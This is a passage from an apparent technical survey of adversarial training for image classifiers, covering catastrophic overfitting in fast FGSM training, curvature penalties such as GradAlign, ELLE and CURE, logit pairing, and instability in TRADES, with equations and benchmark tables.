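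The failed versions had become fairly robust during training, then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, a slow decline that also affects PGD training.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a ResNet-18 and no random start. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step had been enough to find nearly the worst case.

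Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a similar run every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Testing with three-step PGD would not have revealed the collapse, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

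In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had fitted adversarial examples at the training distance, and the 2/255 step landed in a vulnerable region between those examples and the clean input. They call this epsilon overfitting.

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy against it fell. With this early stopping, FGSM training without a random start reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but the network had not finished learning and classified only 71.14% of unaltered images correctly.

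### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network only learns to handle inputs at the corners of the allowed region. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations tended to lie between the original input and the region's boundary on a collapsed network, and closer to the boundary on a robust one.

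Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner before training on it. This made the examples only as varied as those from FGSM, yet robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. Corner examples are evidently good enough for training if they are at the right corners.

They argued instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. The gradient step partly undoes the random offset on some pixels, and clipping cuts off the excess on others. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average Euclidean length equals that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Even a modest reduction helps, because the error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the length. With early stopping in both cases, FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the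 same as the 45.60% with a random start.

A shorter step only raises the radius at which training collapses. Random-start training worked up to a radius of 9/255 in their experiments and collapsed to 0% at 10/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger radii, and TRADES, covered in the next section, has its own instability.

### Penalizing the bend

FGSM finds the worst case exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by comparing the gradient at an input with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

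They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLU units on and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters to blame in deep networks, so they added a general penalty, GradAlign, to the FGSM training loss:

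$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\right)\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)$$

GradAlign prevented the collapse even at a radius of 32/255, and at 8/255 in runs of up to 200 epochs. However, it makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone, because reducing its penalty requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights, a procedure called double backpropagation.

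An older penalty, CURE, compares the gradients at the original input and at the FGSM point:

$$\left\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},y) - \nabla_x L(x,y)\right\|_2$$

CURE penalizes the difference between the loss gradients at the clean input and the FGSM-perturbed input. For a small step, the length of this difference is approximately that of Hδ, the Hessian multiplied by the FGSM perturbation, so it measures curvature along the attack direction. It falls if the gradients line up, but also if both shrink, whereas GradAlign depends only on their directions. CURE also needs double backpropagation, as does local linearity regularization (LLR), which searches for the point where the straight-line approximation to the loss is worst. The section on CURE discusses LLR.

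Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid the extra cost by using only values of the loss. Their penalty, ELLE, picks two random points x_a and x_b within the radius and a third point on the line between them, x_c = (1−t)x_a + t x_b, with t drawn at random from 0 to 1:

$$E = \left(L(x_c) - (1-t)\,L(x_a) - t\,L(x_b)\right)^2$$

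If the loss is a straight line between x_a and x_b, the penalty is zero. For a smooth loss, the quantity inside the brackets is approximately −½t(1−t) times the second derivative along x_b − x_a, so the method penalizes curvature without computing a Hessian. It can also detect kinks in ReLU networks, which the Hessian does not capture. The ELLE-A variant raises the penalty to full strength only when E rises unusually far above its past values, then gradually reduces it.

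Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the penalties on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack:

| Method | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR | 42.18% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD training | 46.95% | 24.77% |

FGSM training without a penalty scored 0%. ELLE took less than half as long as the older penalties, but none of the penalties matched PGD training, and the gap was wider at the larger radius. A more linear loss makes a single attack step more reliable, but not as good as ten steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a similar penalty with a rescaled attack step.

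It is less clear that losing linearity causes the collapse. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021), experiments on a simple network suggest that keeping the loss function close to linear may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

### Noise instead of a penalty

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, came to a similar conclusion by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the logits instead of the gradients at the two points, which halved the training time and improved the results. Then they dropped the alignment and kept only the noise on the image, which was enough to prevent the collapse. N-FGSM, a related method from the same year, draws noise from a wider range than the radius, usually up to 2ε, and does not clip the result back.

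Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods under identical conditions at a radius of 8/255, with three runs of each. These are average robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 minutes |
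| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 minutes |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 minutes |

Noise did about as well as GradAlign in a third of the time. ELLE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a low average and a standard deviation of 25 points, which two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. Under 50-step PGD, ELLE still averaged 47.19%, so PGD overestimated its robustness by about 15 points. The benchmark evaluates the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, which may have masked gradients. This selection can also hide a collapse by picking a checkpoint from before it. Even plain FGSM training scored 37.28% this way.

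Adding noise does not always prevent collapse either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM collapsed at large radii or in long training runs. Adding ELLE to it at 12/255 raised robust accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% robust accuracy for N-FGSM at 8/255. A method that avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore still collapse in harder settings.

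### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues published in June 2026, changes the length of the attack step instead of penalizing the loss. Suppose g is the input gradient, p its sign and g′ the gradient after a trial step of size α₀ along p. If the loss is quadratic, it is highest along p at:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1}$$

The fraction in the denominator compares the slope after the trial step with the slope before it. In the one-dimensional example with a curvature of 50, a trial step of 0.01 halves the slope from 1 to 0.5. The formula then gives a step of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which reaches exactly the point where the loss peaks. If the slope does not fall, the step is set to its maximum, twice the radius.

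Training already computes g to build the attack, and it can obtain g′ with little extra computation while updating the weights. Because g′ comes too late to change that batch's attack, SORA smooths the slope ratio over past batches and uses the result for the next one. It then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. A drop in the cosine between the two gradients is also an early sign of collapse. In one run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

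On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same settings as on the other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues found no settings for the competing methods that worked well there without a significant loss elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so its adaptation to curvature had little effect.

They attribute catastrophic overfitting to large, fixed perturbations with too little variety. Their own experiments suggest that size matters more than variety. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% with the full method, 45.35% without the random choice of step for each pixel, and 17.23% without the curvature-based step size. These results fit Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation better than Wong and colleagues'.

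### Weight drift and other recent explanations

Other recent work looks for the cause of the collapse in what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsing network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image's content. The FGSM perturbation would then act as the pattern, which would explain how accuracy on attacked images can exceed accuracy on clean ones. Both accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface, but they differ on whether the bend or the change in features comes first. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a remedy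 that relies on the choice of ℓp norm and uses no noise.

During training, Pan kept a running average of past weights, which stayed at 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current weights collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift.

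The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan applied it to a stronger single-step method that penalizes differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four when resets were enabled. Those four runs averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training. But only one of them triggered any resets, and Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

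Pan measured the drift in plain FGSM training, but the resets fail there because the average eventually drifts too. The argument that averaging cancels the drift depends on the drift having no consistent direction, and Pan says this is not true of plain FGSM.

The sharpest conflict is over whether collapse lowers the training loss. Under the degenerate-minimum account it does, because a bent surface lowers the loss on FGSM examples, and the jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% supports this. But Pan found that the loss was no lower at the collapsed end of the line. Label smoothing, which Pan used in training, may explain part of the disagreement. It gives the wrong classes a share of the target probability and so penalizes high confidence. A collapsed network could classify more FGSM examples correctly and still have the same loss if it had also become overconfident. Repeating Pan's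 measurement without label smoothing would test this.

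## Logit pairing and TRADES: rugged loss surfaces from matching outputs

A classifier is robust if its output barely changes anywhere within the perturbation radius, so some defences penalize differences between its outputs on two inputs. Training applies this penalty only at the inputs it compares, so the network can still behave quite differently between them. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three such penalties and reported a large gain on ImageNet. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing turned out to give almost no protection, and adversarial logit pairing added little to adversarial training. TRADES, a later method that also matches outputs, usually works but sometimes produces a network with masked gradients.

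### Three penalties on the logits

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares each image x with an adversarial version x̃ of the same image. For a batch of m images, it minimizes:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\left(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

Here J is the adversarial training loss, z(x) is the vector of logits, D is an ℓ2 loss between two such vectors, and λ is the penalty's weight. Kannan and colleagues computed J on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. They argued that adversarial training teaches a network to label an altered photograph of a cat as a cat, but gives no signal that the altered photograph resembles the original. They expected that matching the logits would supply this signal and encourage the network to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

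Clean logit pairing (CLP) uses no adversarial examples. It pairs random clean images, which usually belong to different classes, and adds their logit difference to the ordinary training loss:

$$J_{\mathrm{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} D\left(z(x_i),\, z(x_{i+m/2})\right)$$

Kannan and colleagues included CLP to measure how much the pairing loss contributed by itself, and were surprised by how well it did. They guessed that CLP kept the logits small and so discouraged overconfidence. To test this, they tried logit squeezing (LSQ), which replaces the pairing term with a penalty on the size of each image's logits, ‖z(x_i)‖. CLP and LSQ need little more computation than ordinary training, and both relied on adding Gaussian noise to the training images.

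These were the claimed accuracies under white-box PGD. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the ImageNet attacks were targeted:

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | ALP | Cheaper penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (LSQ) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (CLP) |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |

The attacks used 40 steps on MNIST and at most ten on the other datasets. On MNIST, training with Gaussian noise and no penalty raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might bring robustness, but it could equally have meant that the attack was too weak.

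### Meeting the penalty without becoming robust

Suppose two images from different classes have logits (5, −5) and (−5, 5), so the squared distance between the logits is 200. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten changes the logits to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and cuts the squared distance to 2. As with defensive distillation, the rescaling leaves all decisions and adversarial examples unchanged. But here the logits shrink, so the gradient does not vanish, and any gradient masking must have another cause.

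Shrinking the logits raises the cross-entropy on each of these images from about 0.00005 to 0.31, so the cross-entropy term counteracts the shrinking. A network can balance the two terms by giving every training image a similar, modest gap between its logits. Neither term constrains the loss away from the training images and their noisy copies, so the loss there can have bumps and hollows that stop a gradient attack.

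ALP constrains the logits at one more point per image, where the training attack ends. The penalty is small if the logits stay the same throughout the radius, but also if the loss surface leads the attack to a point where they happen to match those of the clean image. Single-step training has the same degenerate minimum. Using several attack steps makes this minimum harder to reach but does not rule it out.

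Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, pointed out two further weaknesses. ALP also trains on clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' objective trains only on the worst input the attack can find. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks, which a network can resist while still being vulnerable to untargeted ones.

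### More steps against ALP

Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code significantly reduced the model's accuracy. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At a radius of 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and predicted the attack's randomly chosen target class for 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

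In plots, the loss around some images was lower and bumpier for the ALP model than for an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps to succeed on the ALP model, but accuracy fell to roughly 0% for both networks. ALP had therefore slowed the search for adversarial examples without eliminating them.

Engstrom and colleagues' result is not fully comparable with the claimed 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models. The model Engstrom and colleagues tested had also learned its labels from clean images only, while the original paper mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training, so the result does not settle how well that combination works.

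### Searching over step size and restarts

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested all three penalties, with and without adversarial training. The team trained most of the models themselves because Kannan and colleagues had released none for CLP or LSQ. They then searched for the best step size and number of steps for PGD, and ran the attack with those settings from many random starting points.

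On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255 from one start, and the strongest took 200 steps of 50/255 from each of 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they went from ten steps of 2/255 and one start to 400 steps of 4/255 and 100 starts. The radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the others, and the Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted. Each entry gives accuracy under the default attack, then under the strongest:

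| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| LSQ | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, labels on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial images | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
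| All adversarial images | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| All adversarial images, with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

CLP and LSQ collapsed on every dataset. ALP without adversarial training stayed robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but collapsed on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under attack also fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for a model that Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned for Tiny ImageNet. Only ALP combined with adversarial training remained about as robust as adversarial training alone on all three datasets.

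It is less clear whether adding ALP to adversarial training helps. When half the training images were adversarial, ALP raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 to 4.1 points. When all of them were adversarial, ALP changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the 0.2-point gain amounts to two images, and it came with a 4.2-point drop in accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, the default attack had also wrongly made ALP with full adversarial training look more robust than full adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP's remaining gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

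Their tests also supported Engstrom and colleagues' objection to targeted training. On Tiny ImageNet, with ALP and half the training images adversarial, accuracy under the strongest attack was 20.1% with untargeted training attacks and 13.5% with targeted ones. But switching from targeted to untargeted training attacks lowered accuracy on clean images from 45.2% to 37.4%.

Changing the attack's step size and number of steps on MNIST reduced LSQ's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts accounted for the rest of the drop. A large step can pass over a small bump in the loss surface that would stop a smaller step.

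Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for single images on the CLP network. On some images, only a few runs reached a loss of 2.3. With ten classes, a loss that high guarantees an error because the correct class has a probability below 10%. CLP is therefore an exception to Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that PGD comes close to the strongest attack possible using gradients, at least when PGD is run with ordinary settings.

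SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, did no better. It estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on random nearby inputs, so it climbs the same rugged surface. With one start on MNIST, it left CLP with 44.8% accuracy and LSQ with 54.1%.

A distorted loss surface does not prove that a network is weak, either. On MNIST, the network trained with ALP but without adversarial training often had a local maximum of the loss exactly at the clean image, where a gradient attack without a random start could get stuck. It still kept 88.9% accuracy under an attack with 10,000 restarts.

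### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also matched outputs, but derived their penalty from a decomposition of the error. A model's robust error is its ordinary error plus its boundary error, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary. TRADES has one term for each:

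$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over classes of p_i(x) log(p_i(x)/p_i(x+δ)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Zhang and colleagues proved that an objective of this form gives a tight upper bound on the robust error when there are two classes. The version for more classes is a heuristic extension. A higher β puts more weight on robustness. In one series of experiments on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 87.01% to 81.72%.

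The training attack in TRADES maximizes the same KL divergence that the penalty measures. In ALP, the attack optimizes a classification loss, and the penalty then compares logits at the point the attack reached. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. TRADES therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before the first step. The divergence is approximately quadratic this close to the image, so the direction of the first step depends on the random noise and the curvature.

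With β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031, while Mądry and colleagues' model reached 47.04%. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered TRADES's accuracy only to 56.43%. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% with AutoAttack, so the original model was largely as robust as claimed. TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions and is still widely used. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports that TRADES outperformed classic adversarial training overall when fine-tuning pre-trained networks.

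### Unstable runs on CIFAR-100

The same training procedure can also produce a much weaker model by chance. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and changed only the random seed between some of the runs. They compared a normal run with an unstable one:

| Attack | Normal run | Unstable run |
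|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable model looks better under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The black-box Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 12.15%, more than 16 points below its accuracy under white-box PGD, which is a sign of masked gradients.

Seven of ten seeds were unstable at this setting. Choosing between runs by PGD accuracy makes the problem worse, because it favours the unstable ones. At that rate, someone who trains three networks has a 97% chance of getting at least one unstable network, and may well pick it as the best.

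Li and colleagues found that instability was more likely with small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and many classes. It resembles catastrophic overfitting, but the training attack takes ten steps, and the ten-step PGD score rises instead of collapsing. The instability disappeared when they replaced the KL attack in training with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which suggests that the KL attack is necessary for it. The KL attack's dependence on noise and curvature at its first step may contribute, but this experiment does not isolate that effect.

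### The first-order stationary condition

To detect the unstable runs, Li and colleagues used a measure of how completely an attack has finished its search. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, had introduced it as the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If an attack on the image x⁰ has reached the point xᵏ, and g is the gradient of the loss there, then:

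$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

This is the largest further rise in loss that moving elsewhere within the radius could produce if the loss were linear from xᵏ onwards. A pixel value already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss contributes nothing, and one at the opposite limit contributes 2ε|g_i|. FOSC is therefore zero when the attack has pushed every pixel to the limit that raises the loss, or when the gradient is zero.

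In the background section's example of a sharply curved loss, the radius is 0.1 and the full step overshoots the peak, ending where the slope is −4. FOSC is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8 at that point, compared with zero at the peak, so the attack could still increase the loss a lot by turning back.

Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by FOSC. Loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. They used FOSC to schedule adversarial training, starting with weak attacks and requiring lower values as training went on.

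In the unstable TRADES runs, FOSC is high, which means PGD is still far from converged when it stops. Li and colleagues also measured step-wise gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the gradients that one attack computes at different steps. These gradients point in similar directions on a smooth surface, but much less so in the unstable runs, where the gradient at one step is a poor predictor of the gradient at the next. Together, the high FOSC and low similarity suggest a rugged surface.

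FOSC is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it would not detect gradient masking caused by a flat loss, as in defensive distillation. It also grows with the gradient's size, so a threshold chosen for one kind of network may not suit another.

### The proposed repair and later checks

Some unstable runs recovered by themselves during training, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. To try to induce this recovery, they monitor FOSC as the model trains and add Gaussian noise to the input images when the value passes a threshold. They also suggest choosing more stable settings, or retraining when PGD and AutoAttack give very different results.

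No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites the finding and includes a masking detector called FOSC in a testing toolkit, but does not retest TRADES. Its detector also measures something different, the average length of the input gradient, and warns when this exceeds 0.1. It would therefore flag a steep loss whether or not an attack had finished maximizing it. One of the two models it flags is Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, whose AutoAttack accuracy of 43.21% is only about 3 points below their published PGD figure. The gap in the unstable TRADES run was 18 points, so this warning looks more like a false alarm.

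The usual settings reduce the risk. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, ran TRADES as a baseline with β = 6, the value originally recommended for CIFAR-10. At that value, Li and colleagues saw at most one unstable run in ten on CIFAR-100. But even if all ten runs were stable, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, so a single TRADES model still needs a stronger test than ten-step PGD.

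## CURE and local linearity regularization: curvature penalties that largely held up

CURE and local linearity regularization (LLR) penalize the shape of the loss, whereas logit pairing and TRADES compare a network's outputs at two points and do not constrain the loss between them. Both CURE and LLR have largely held up against later attacks. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the original networks, CURE lost less than 3 percentage points of its claimed robust accuracy and LLR lost nothing.

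### How adversarial training changes curvature

CURE, short for curvature regularization, came out of a study of how adversarial training changes the loss surface. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks, already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, for 20 and 10 epochs respectively on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Starting from trained networks let them attribute any change in the surface to the adversarial examples.

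Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the loss's curvature along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions, so a loss with only small eigenvalues is nearly linear. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones, on average over 100 test images.

To pick up the kinks of a ReLU network, they approximated the Hessian's effect on a vector z by the change in the gradient over a finite step of size h:

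$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)}{h}$$

Lower curvature also made single-step attacks nearly as effective as multi-step ones. At a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

This is compatible with the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Their argument concerned the slope of the loss, which can be steep because the small effects of many pixels add up. Curvature determines whether the loss rises faster or slower than it would at a constant slope, so both can make a network vulnerable.

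### Bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues supported the observation with a theorem for two classes. Suppose the model misclassifies an input once the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 for cross-entropy. The margin c = t − L(x) is how far the loss still has to rise. Let r* be the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that raises the loss to t according to the second-order Taylor expansion. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and u the unit vector along which the curvature is ν. A loss that starts with slope s and has constant curvature ν rises by c after a distance d(s), and the theorem bounds the length of r* by two such distances:

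$$d(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}, \qquad d(\|g\|) \le \|r^*\| \le d(|g^\top u|)$$

The lower bound comes from assuming the attacker has a direction with both the full slope ‖g‖ and the full curvature ν. Moving a distance a along it would raise the loss by ‖g‖a + ½νa², and no real direction can raise it more. Setting this equal to c and solving for a gives d(‖g‖). The upper bound uses the actual direction u, where the slope is |gᵀu|.

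With a gradient norm of 1, a margin of 1 and an alignment |gᵀu| of 0.5, the bounds are:

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Tripling the curvature from 4 to 12 therefore brings the nearest adversarial example closer by a third or slightly more. The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly along u. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

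The theorem is about the Taylor expansion, so it holds for the network only where the expansion is accurate. In the background section's example of a flat loss, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the original input, so the expansion predicts that the loss never rises and r* is infinite. Yet the model already makes an error at a distance of 0.064. A guarantee for the network needs a limit on the curvature at every point the attacker can reach. The curvature certificates in the section on detecting masked gradients provide this limit.

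A tiny gradient can inflate the bounds even when the boundary is close. Suppose a two-class model's correct logit leads by 15 and the gap closes by 1 for each unit of distance. The boundary is then 15 units away. The wrong class has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the gradient and curvature are both roughly equal to that number. With a margin of log 2, the formula puts the nearest adversarial example about 2,100 units away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that a network with small gradients can resist gradient attacks and still be vulnerable. Under their theorem, lower curvature improves the bounds only when the gradient and margin stay the same, but training can change all three.

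### The CURE penalty

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks to have low curvature without any adversarial examples. A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which discourages large curvature of either sign. It equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, so no one has to compute the matrix. Substituting the finite difference gives:

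$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_z\|Hz\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\right\|^2$$

Averaging over random directions is wasteful when only a few directions have large curvature, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient, and the measured cosines agreed. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to unit length, which also suits ℓ∞ attacks:

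$$R(x) = \left\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\right\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\|_2}$$

The training objective is the ordinary loss plus R times a weight that includes the factor 1/h². The weight is 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet.

The step size h sets the distance over which the penalty pushes the loss to be linear. If h is very small, the penalty misses kinks farther from the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then held it constant. They say pixel values run from 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would change each value by only 0.03 brightness levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change would be about 7/255, which is close to the attack radius and suits the penalty's purpose much better.

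CURE perturbs the image in the same direction as FGSM training, but the bend in the loss that undermines FGSM training raises CURE's penalty, because it makes the gradient differ between the two ends of the step. The loss could still curve in directions the penalty doesn't measure, so the researchers estimated the sum of squared eigenvalues from 100 random directions. This estimate fell during training along with the penalty.

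Fine-tuning took 20 epochs, with two backward passes to compute the penalty, compared with about ten for a strong training attack. These were the claimed results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, under 20-step PGD:

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
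| WideResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

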